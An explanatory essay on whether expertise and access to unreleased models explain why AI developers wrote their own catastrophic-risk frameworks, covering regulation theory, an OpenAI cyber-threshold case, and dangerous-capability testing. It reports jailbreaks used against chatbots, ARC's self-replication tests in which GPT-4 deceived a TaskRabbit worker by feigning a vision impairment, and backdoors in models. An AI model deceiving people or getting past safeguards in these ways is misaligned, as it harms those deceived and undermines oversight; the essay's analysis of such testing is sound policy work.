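# Did expertise and model access lead AI developers to write their own catastrophic-risk rules?

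## The developers' rules and the explanation to be tested

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company publishes its own rules for models that could help cause a catastrophe. The company names abilities it considers dangerous, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, and commits to having safeguards in place before it releases or further trains a model with those abilities. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, describes these documents as the first catastrophic-risk frameworks that major AI companies shared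 with the public.

The expertise explanation is that developers, rather than governments, wrote the catastrophic-risk rules because only developers had the three things needed to write them: the unreleased models, the staff to test those models, and threat knowledge. Threat knowledge is knowledge of how someone builds a weapon or carries out an attack, and which steps are hardest. The explanation is a causal claim, so it could be false even if developers did know far more than anyone else. They may have had other reasons to write rules, and governments may have had other reasons not to.

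### What a framework contains

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, is an external evaluator, a body outside both government and the developer that tests the developer's models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements, which can be summarized as thresholds, tests, safeguards and decisions.

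A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added new protections. Each threshold is based on a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Thresholds for weapons often depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task compared with other available tools. For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

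The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These test whether the model could help cause large-scale harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will look harmless in these tests even if it could answer them all. Testers therefore want a safeguards-removed model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests.

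Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. Others limit what people can do with the released product, through refusals, filters and monitoring. Eight of the twelve companies also set conditions under which they would halt development. Every framework provides for some oversight of these decisions, inside or outside the company.

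The twelve differ more on the parts that require technical means. All describe deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. Some of the companies without those parts, such as Cohere and Naver, do not train models as capable as the leaders', so the pattern gives the expertise explanation a little support. xAI weakens this support somewhat, because it trains frontier models and METR found no such testing commitment in its framework either.

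### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

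A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

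OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using pass marks it set in advance. Slower studies with human experts can follow. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. A second report covers the safeguards. The panel then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and the testing is feasible.

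On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, and while taking it discovered and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

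In a single announcement on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It released Astra on September 3, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

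The prescribed halt turned out to be partial. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also stopped certain training for two weeks after a different unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI itself decided when the new controls were good enough for work to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then.

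This case shows all three inputs. Wording the threshold required knowledge of attacks. Testing required the unreleased model and the ability to build a new test when the old one was no longer very informative. The framework gave the decision to release to OpenAI's leadership, so outsiders with the same results could have reached their own verdict but could not have stopped the release. The case does not show that only OpenAI could have done the testing. In August the company said it would have government agencies and selected safety organizations test Astra's capabilities. Permission to test a model before the public can use it is called pre-release access, and a developer that grants it no longer has sole access to the model.

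### Who published first

Anthropic was the first developer to adopt such rules, and its original Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and called for new evaluations each time the computing power behind a model grew fourfold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the matching protections were ready.

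OpenAI followed with a test version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Google DeepMind was third, publishing its framework before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed at that summit to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve of the twenty that had done so by December 2025.

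If expertise explains the rules, we would expect leading developers to publish first, as three did. But we would expect the same if they were anxious to head off legislation, or if their founders worried about catastrophe more than other people did, so the order of publication can't show which explanation is right. The companies also seem to have drawn partly on outside ideas, since the concept came from METR and Anthropic based its levels on a government model.

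### What Schmidt and Sunak argued

The expertise explanation is older than the frameworks. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy took effect, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued on NBC's *Meet the Press* that people in government could not get the rules right. Hetzner reported for Fortune, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, that Schmidt thought no one outside the industry could know the technology well enough to define reasonable boundaries. He wanted "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom.

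Schmidt had run one of the companies in question, though he had also chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and knew the government's side. His second reason was that premature regulation, especially from government, is always too restrictive. Someone could believe this even if they thought officials were well informed.

Five months later, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, accepted part of Schmidt's premise but drew a different conclusion. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organizations developing it. He added that these organizations did not always understand what their models could become capable of and were competing to build the best models fastest, so he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". He also claimed one kind of expertise for the state, saying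 that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security".

Sunak's remedy was to build up testing inside government. In the speech, he announced what became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he said the companies had given Britain privileged access to their models. The developers' control over model access was therefore weakening within weeks of the first framework.

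He gave two reasons for holding back on legislation. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood, which fits the expertise explanation. He also cited a presumption in favor of innovation, which he called a point of principle. That presumption would have kept Britain from legislating quickly even if its officials had known everything the developers knew. It is impossible to tell from a speech how much each reason weighed in the decision, but lack of knowledge was not the only one he gave.

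### Three claims inside one explanation

People who say that developers wrote the rules because of their expertise may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

The mildest version of the explanation is the head-start claim, that developers wrote rules first because they had the models, the testers and the knowledge of threats before anyone else. This could be true even if a government would have written cruder rules at the time, or good ones a year or two later.

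The necessity claim goes much further, holding that nobody could have written any workable rules without those inputs. A single sound rule from an author who lacked them would count against it, and some rules seem to need very little inside knowledge. For example, drafters don't need to know how to culture a virus to write a law against releasing a powerful model until an independent body has tested it. The developers also wrote their rules with an incomplete understanding, so Sunak's question about laws for something not fully understood gives the necessity claim less support than it seems to. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that the evaluations were "fundamentally difficult", as Kasirzadeh notes, and it published the policy before working out the details of its fourth safety level.

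Schmidt also made the deference claim, that governments should leave the rules to developers because developers know most. This is a claim about what ought to happen, and it needs premises about incentives and legitimacy that technical skill cannot supply. Kasirzadeh's criticism of Anthropic's first policy illustrates the difficulty. Whether a catastrophe begins at 10,000 deaths or at 100,000 is partly a question of who has the authority to put a value on human life, and biologists and engineers have no special standing to answer it.

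Governments also have ways to use what firms know other than deferring to them. Under management-based regulation, the law requires firms to write and follow their own risk plans but leaves the choice of measures to them. California's Senate Bill 53 works this way, requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Under delegated self-certification, a regulator lets a firm judge whether its own product or model meets the rules, but can still write those rules itself. Someone who accepts that developers know most could favor either arrangement, or neither.

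Evidence for one of the three claims is therefore not evidence for the others. If it turned out that no official anywhere had access to an unreleased model before September 2023, for example, the head-start claim would look stronger. That finding would not settle whether officials could have drafted a useful law without that access, and it would be irrelevant to whether they should defer to companies now.

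### Three tests

We can't observe what better-informed governments would have done in 2023, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. One is between risk domains, because people other than the developers have sometimes held the threat knowledge. States keep the secrets of nuclear weapons design, and developers have turned to outside specialists for knowledge of biology. If threat knowledge determines who writes the rules, its holders should have written them in those domains, or at least shaped them heavily. If developers wrote the thresholds anyway, in-house knowledge doesn't explain why they did. This comparison most directly tests the necessity claim.

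Another comparison is between periods when an outsider, such as UK AISI or CAISI, had access to models and periods when it did not. CAISI is the US government's AI testing center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was called CAISSI by October 2026. If lack of access held governments back, government rules should become more detailed after an outsider gains access and stall after it loses access. But access may come with money, staff and political attention, any of which could lead to rules by itself, and this weakens the inference. The comparison also could not establish the deference claim, though an institute that tested models as well as the developers did would remove that claim's main premise.

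The remaining comparison is between the developers. Some had similar models, similar staff and access to the same advisers, yet wrote different rules or wrote them at different times. Knowledge that two companies share cannot explain a difference between them, so these cases can show that expertise was not enough to produce a framework. Because every company compared had expertise, they cannot show that it was unnecessary.

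## How a gap in knowledge can leave rule-writing to firms

The expertise explanation applies to AI the older idea that governments rely on the firms they regulate when only those firms understand the business. The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a formal model of this idea in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017).

### McCarty's model

In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate a firm or industry. The policy area is "complex" because the firm knows far more than the others about what each possible policy would do. The agency finds it very hard to develop its own expertise and can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself.

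The legislature therefore has to decide on the agency's powers while the firm holds most of the knowledge. The firm decides how much effort to put into self-regulation, and the agency learns from what it sees. An AI agency would find out which tests matter by watching a developer apply its own framework. It could not learn this way about a danger the developer never tested for.

McCarty's main result is that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favors the firm. He also finds that a firm invests less in self-regulation when the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use what the firm has worked out to impose rules the firm doesn't want. Expertise alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm will write good rules, or any rules, since its choice also depends on what it expects the government to do with them.

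McCarty had made a related argument about finance in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), a chapter that begins with the reform debates after the 2007 financial crisis. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, read it as a warning against seeing corruption everywhere. Officials who sincerely pursue the public interest may still write rules that suit industry, because they need specialized information from business. Such rules may even serve the public better than a ban or no regulation.

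Collusion between officials and firms could produce much the same rules as ignorance would, so AI rules that suit developers are not evidence of a knowledge gap. The right remedy depends on the cause, because splitting information among several agencies might make collusion harder but could leave each agency even more dependent on industry insiders. McCarty proposes giving officials training and careers that depend less on the regulated industry. Moss and Carpenter add that regulation can sometimes overcome the problem of complexity through the information it produces, and they cite American drug regulation as an example.

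How well the model fits AI depends on whether the agency can learn only by watching the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports part of this premise, judging that developers naturally have more and earlier information than regulators and that some tacit knowledge may be hard to pass on even if the law requires sharing. But a government institute that can test an AI model itself no longer depends on watching the developer. The premise still fits systems that a company uses only internally, because regulators cannot independently find out which of these exist or what they can do, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

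### When should a regulator let the firm decide?

A small calculation shows how much a regulator needs to know before it should write the rule itself. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from McCarty.

Suppose the right rule is a number between -1 and 1, where higher numbers are more permissive and every value is equally likely. The firm knows the right number but wants a rule that is more permissive by *b*. The regulator wants the right rule but knows only the range. The harm from a wrong rule is the square of the error, so large errors do much more harm than small ones.

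A regulator that has to guess does best by choosing 0, the middle of the range, for an expected loss of 1/3. If it lets the firm decide, the rule is always off by the firm's bias, *b*, so the loss is *b*². Delegation is better when *b*² is less than 1/3, or when *b* is below about 0.58. An uninformed regulator should therefore accept a fairly large bias.

Now suppose the government sets up a testing institute, which can tell the regulator only whether the right rule lies above or below 0. The regulator then chooses 0.5 or -0.5, and its expected loss falls to 1/12. This crude finding removes three quarters of the uncertainty, measured as variance, and lowers the cut-off for delegation to about 0.29. The regulator should therefore let a firm with a bias of 0.4 write the rule before the institute opens, but not afterwards.

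If the firm's bias is only 0.1, though, the institute has to narrow the range from a width of 2 to about 0.35 before the regulator does better by deciding for itself. The closer a developer's interests are to the public's, the more an institute has to learn before the regulator is justified in taking over the decision.

The regulator can also combine the two approaches by letting the firm choose any rule up to a limit. If *b* is 0.5, the best limit is 0.5. When the right rule is below 0, the firm chooses the rule it prefers and the loss is 0.25. When the right rule is above 0, the limit stops it from doing so and the average loss is 1/12. The overall expected loss is 1/6, compared with 1/4 under free delegation and 1/3 from guessing. To set this limit, the regulator needs to know roughly how far the firm's wishes differ from the public's, but it needs none of the firm's technical knowledge.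 Even in this simple model, where the firm knows everything and the regulator almost nothing, the regulator can write a useful rule. This counts against the necessity claim, that nobody without the developers' inputs could have written workable rules.

The same numbers illustrate the fear of expropriation. Suppose the firm has to pay to discover the right rule, and the regulator will choose 0 if the firm doesn't do the research. With *b* at 0.4, the firm's expected loss from a rule of 0 is 1/3 plus 0.16, or about 0.49. If the firm does the research and the regulator accepts its rule, the firm loses nothing, so the research is worth 0.49 to it. But a regulator who knows the firm's bias could subtract 0.4 from the firm's rule and impose the result. The firm would then lose 0.16, making the research worth only 0.33, and a firm that had to spend 0.4 on it would not go ahead.

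Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, study a richer version of this trade-off, in which a government passes a broad law without knowing exactly what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, the government and producers bargain, and then either the government or an industry body adjusts the rules. Greater uncertainty favors self-regulation because the industry body can adjust the rules more easily. But self-regulation also strengthens producers in the bargaining, which does more harm the further their interests are from consumers'.

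Grajzl and Murrell assume that self-regulation is cheaper, partly because producers know more about their own practices. Their model shows what follows if firms have this advantage, but it isn't evidence that AI developers had it. In their model, self-regulation also means the state has deliberately handed over lawmaking power. AI developers received no such power in 2023 and published their frameworks voluntarily.

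### Requiring firms to write the plan

A government that knows less than the firms it regulates can also require those firms to write the plans themselves, an approach called management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares it with two more familiar kinds. Technology-based regulation tells firms which equipment or methods to use. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and lets firms decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation applies earlier, while the firm is still planning.

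Under the food safety rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, for example, each meat and poultry plant has to write its own plan for controlling contamination. The plant identifies what could contaminate its food at each stage of processing, finds the points where it can control those hazards, and sets a limit for each point. It also has to monitor the limits and plan what to do when it fails to meet one. The government does not choose the limits or approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate. Frontier safety frameworks have a similar structure, in which the developer sets its own thresholds, tests and responses.

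Coglianese and Lazer argue that officials can set performance limits when they can easily measure the harm, and can prescribe methods when firms work in similar ways with stable technology. They see the strongest case for management-based regulation when neither condition holds. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, because officials can't measure catastrophes that haven't happened and the technology changes quickly.

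Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI in general is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules to be the main form of regulation. They add that regulators can know less than the firms they regulate. Their examples range from self-driving cars to social media and hiring software. The few companies that train frontier models are much more alike than these examples, so the argument from variety is weaker for catastrophic risk. Coglianese and Crum also accept that regulators can add specific requirements where the right practice is clear.

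*From Principles to Rules* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI but relies more on the knowledge gap. Because much of the expertise is in private industry, the paper favors making developers responsible for working out adequate safety practices, while regulators get information from them. It also calls for regulators to build their own expertise and to oversee developers closely, since developers' incentives may not match the public's.

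Regulators need expertise because a firm that knows how to reduce a risk may not want to pay for it, or to reveal what it knows. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator designs the law to make them. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires large users to plan how to reduce their use but not to follow the plan. Coglianese and Crum add that firms may just "go through the motions" without continuing oversight. They conclude that a regulator or outside auditor has to check the work and needs information about how the company trained and runs its system.

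An auditor of a frontier developer would have to judge whether a dangerous-capability evaluation was hard enough. A model can score low because it is harmless, because the questions were poor, or because the testers failed to draw out its abilities. An auditor who can't tell which explanation is right can confirm only that the company ran the test it promised. Judging a plan takes less knowledge than writing one from scratch, but still a good deal.

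The record in other industries is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite research finding less toxic air pollution in states that required prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety planning began. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge that such strategies are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

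A knowledge gap could explain why governments in 2023 did not write detailed capability thresholds. It does not as easily explain why they did not at least require developers to write their own, since US regulators had been using that approach for decades. Officials might have struggled to judge what developers wrote, but they could have required its publication and hired outside experts while they learned.

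### Rules that forestall a law

The main rival theory tries to explain why a company would spend money on rules that nobody requires, which the knowledge gap leaves unexplained. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that voluntary restraint can prevent a stricter law. They treat politics as a market that consumers must pay to enter, because citizens who want a law have to organize and lobby for it. Citizens will do so only if the law's benefit over what firms already do exceeds the cost of the campaign.

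Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a law would be worth 10 to citizens and a campaign to pass it would cost them 4. If the industry does nothing, citizens gain 6 by campaigning. If it voluntarily adopts measures worth slightly more than 6, the rest of the law is worth less than the campaign would cost, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile and the industry avoids the remaining requirements. Companies usually keep a rival out of a market by making entry less rewarding. Here the industry makes campaigning less rewarding by giving its opponents much of what they want.

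The public does not necessarily lose from this bargain. Citizens save the money and effort of campaigning, and firms get milder rules than they would have faced. Under this theory, the voluntary rules can therefore be substantive, and they must be good enough to end the demand for a law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. The measure is indirect, because places where more people join conservation groups may also have customers and employees who press firms to pollute less.

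Experiments offer more direct evidence that voluntary rules can weaken support for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The AI frameworks should therefore have had a weaker effect, since many of the companies that promised a framework had not published one. The experiments show that companies can use voluntary rules to avoid stricter laws, but not that any AI developer was trying to do so.

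This theory doesn't require firms to know more than the government, since an industry could forestall a law that officials were able to write. But both theories could be true of the same company, which might write the first rules because it knows the most and also hope that no others follow.

### What should happen when outsiders learn more

The theories are easier to tell apart once a government institute or external evaluator starts to close the knowledge gap. The table shows what each theory predicts.

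| What to watch | Knowledge gap | Choice of management-based regulation | Forestalling a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government rules after outsiders gain access to models | They become more detailed and move away from what developers prefer | They still require company plans, with better checks, until officials can measure the danger well enough to set limits | They appear only if developers' concessions no longer satisfy the people demanding a law |
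| Government rules after outsiders lose access | Work on them stalls | The duty to plan remains, but checks become superficial | They change only if the threat of a law changes too |
| Developers' own rules | Developers invest less in them if they expect officials with different aims to take over the work | Developers keep writing them, and their quality depends on oversight | They get stricter when a law looks likely and weaker when the threat fades |
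| Risks that outsiders already understand | Outsiders write the rules, or shape them heavily | The law sets limits or methods if officials can measure the harm or firms work alike | Developers still write rules if they fear a law |

Some of these expectations overlap. The knowledge-gap theory could still be right if a government gains access to models and keeps relying on company plans, because plans may suit a fast-changing industry even when officials are well informed. Under the rival theory, better-informed outsiders can also make developers' voluntary rules stricter. If independent test results cut the cost of the campaign in the example from 4 to 1, the industry has to offer measures worth 9 instead of 6 to prevent it.

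A clearer test would be a change of government that brought in officials who shared the developers' outlook. McCarty's model implies that developers would then put more into their own rules, since they would have less reason to fear expropriation. If they had written the rules to prevent legislation, they would put in less.

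## Control of unreleased models

In McCarty's model, the regulator learns about an industry only by watching the firm regulate itself. An AI developer can keep a regulator in that position by not sharing an unreleased AI model, since nobody else can test it while it exists only on the developer's servers. Even with access, a tester who can only type questions into a chatbot learns much less than one who can retrain the model, and cannot answer some questions about danger.

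### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the tester can do | A question about danger that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as customers do | What can an ordinary user get from the finished product, with every filter on? |
| Pre-release interface | Question the model before launch | Is this model too dangerous to release? |
| Safeguards-removed model | Ask harmful questions and get answers | Did the model withhold a dangerous answer, or did it not have one? |
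| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | What could the model do if an attacker trained it for the job? |
| Visible reasoning | Read the steps the model writes before answering | Did the model fail the test, or did it hold back? |
| Weights | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Does the model have a harmful behavior that no ordinary question sets off? |
| Records of training | Read about the data, the methods and the developer's own tests | Had the model already seen the answers? |

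Public access comes too late to inform a decision about release. It also limits testers to the whole product, where refusals and filters can hide the model's capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on customers' use can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. A pre-release interface solves only the timing problem. Testers who don't have a version of the model without safeguards can try jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around the safeguards, but a failed jailbreak proves little because a better one might have worked.

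Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and access to the weights can reveal still more. Testers who see only a model's answers can't try every possible question, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt, or to the model's internal state, would make a harmful output more likely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement that allows this, in which auditors run whatever programs they like on the model but cannot copy it.

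In the Astra case, an outsider could have suspected, as OpenAI did, that the model had already seen the answers to ExploitBench, but would have needed the training records to check.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading private models had mostly relied on questions and answers alone. They concluded that such audits allow much less scrutiny than audits with deeper access and can mislead. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable, treating question-and-answer access as the necessary minimum and pointing out that auditors can easily repeat their queries and see how the system would really behave. In practice, the method is much better at showing that a model is dangerous, which takes only one working attack, than at showing that it is safe, since even a thousand failed attacks may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. A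 developer that wants to show a model is below a threshold needs evidence of safety, so deeper access matters most when an audit finds that the model is below it.

Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to how much a model has changed. Question-and-answer access might be enough for a minor update, while a model far beyond its predecessors would require full access to its internals and detailed records. Testers also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is rarely long enough to design a new test or repair a broken one.

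Developers have reason to be cautious because testers could leak secrets, work out a model's design from its outputs or misuse a version without safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as secure rooms and accounts that expire. If so, developers could share much more than they do.

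### How outsiders tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, six months before any developer had a frontier safety framework. In the meantime, it brought in more than 50 outside experts, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and law. The testing lasted six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). OpenAI also gave some customers a preview. One of them, Nathan Labenz, tested the model full-time for two months, according to his account in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

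The experts used early versions of GPT-4, including one with so few safeguards that it was close to a model with them removed. In a simple measurement of uplift, they put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. But its answers were often too vague to use, and long technical instructions were especially likely to contain mistakes.

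OpenAI reported that the experts could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor and one of the testers, told the Financial Times that he had used it to suggest a new nerve agent. White had connected the model to outside sources such as scientific papers, which may explain the difference. If so, the assessment of GPT-4 depended partly on what the testers could connect to it.

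The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, put GPT-4 in a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC studied whether this program, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. In one exercise, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. But overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

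ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to the risks ARC was testing for. OpenAI's own report acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these risks, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without that evidence.

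For about half a year, only OpenAI and the people it gave access to could study GPT-4. This supports the claim that developers had a head start in access. It gives less support to the idea that only developers had people who could test the model, since outsiders did much of the testing once they had access.

OpenAI also decided how much the outsiders could find out. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the decisions involved in a red-teaming campaign: what to test, who takes part, which models they get and what form their reports take. OpenAI could make these decisions because no law required it to share the model. Its sole access was therefore partly a result of the absence of rules, so it is a weaker explanation for that absence. A government that wanted to know more could have tried to pass a short law requiring access, and would not have needed to see GPT-4 first.

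### What outsiders learned from public models

Other researchers tested available models without an invitation from the developers. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students with no scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four students had one hour with GPT-4 and other chatbots that were already available. The chatbots named four possible pandemic viruses and gave general advice on how a person might obtain one. Two groups used jailbreaks they had found online to get past occasional refusals. The third group told the chatbots it was worried about laboratory leaks, and none of its requests were refused.

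The exercise by Soice and colleagues was too weak to support their conclusion that chatbots would put pandemic agents within wide reach as soon as scientists credibly identified them. It had no comparison group limited to search engines, so it did not measure how much chatbots helped beyond search. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, and nobody tested whether they could have carried out any of the steps. Soice and colleagues themselves noted that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a beginner through causing a pandemic.

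Even so, their paper proposed a rule that third parties skilled in assessing catastrophic biological risks should evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. The paper appeared in June 2023, three months before Anthropic's first policy took effect. The threshold was crude, since size is an imperfect guide to danger, and the authors knew a good deal about pandemics. But they had tested only models that anyone could use, which counts against the claim that writing workable rules required access to unreleased ones.

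RAND, a policy research organization, ran a more careful experiment on models available in summer 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed 12 teams of three and assigned each team one of four fictional scenarios for a biological attack. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet and a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, and RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a measure of viability.

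The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The experts considered none of the plans workable. RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots of the time.

However, the study had only 12 teams, so it could detect only large effects. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points of harm to 0.8 points of help, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as the one they observed. The experiment also covered only planning, which is easier than the laboratory work.

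A team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot. Partway through the study, RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking but without a background in biology or military operations. Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Its score of 5.24 was the highest in the study, though only four experts judged its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. RAND attributed the result mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature, not to jailbreaks.

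For the expertise explanation, the most important limitation of RAND's study was its limited access to models. One of the two chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, and RAND did not test any model that was fine-tuned or free of safeguards. The study therefore could not determine whether a model lacked the answers or refused to give them. Mouton and colleagues also wrote that much of the specialized knowledge needed to assess AI threats was inside the companies.

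But pre-release access didn't guarantee better research. RAND's study had random assignment and a comparison group, and it scored complete plans, whereas the GPT-4 report describes a comparison of research times on selected questions. However, RAND's report came out in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4, and newer models soon made it outdated. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, that the models of that time did raise the risk.

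Pre-release access was therefore essential for deciding whether to release a particular model, but much less important for writing the rule that governs the decision. Anthropic's 2023 policy was largely about thresholds for abilities that its models did not yet have. The company could not have worked out exactly where to set those thresholds by testing existing models, so it had to rely on judgment, as outsiders could have done. Access would have helped outsiders mainly with details, such as which tests give useful results and how quickly models are approaching a threshold.

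### How long the head start lasts

Outsiders can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A researcher can remove their safeguards, fine-tune them and study their internals without permission, and may lack only the training records. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore one estimate of the developers' head start.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The lag had been six to ten months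 for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

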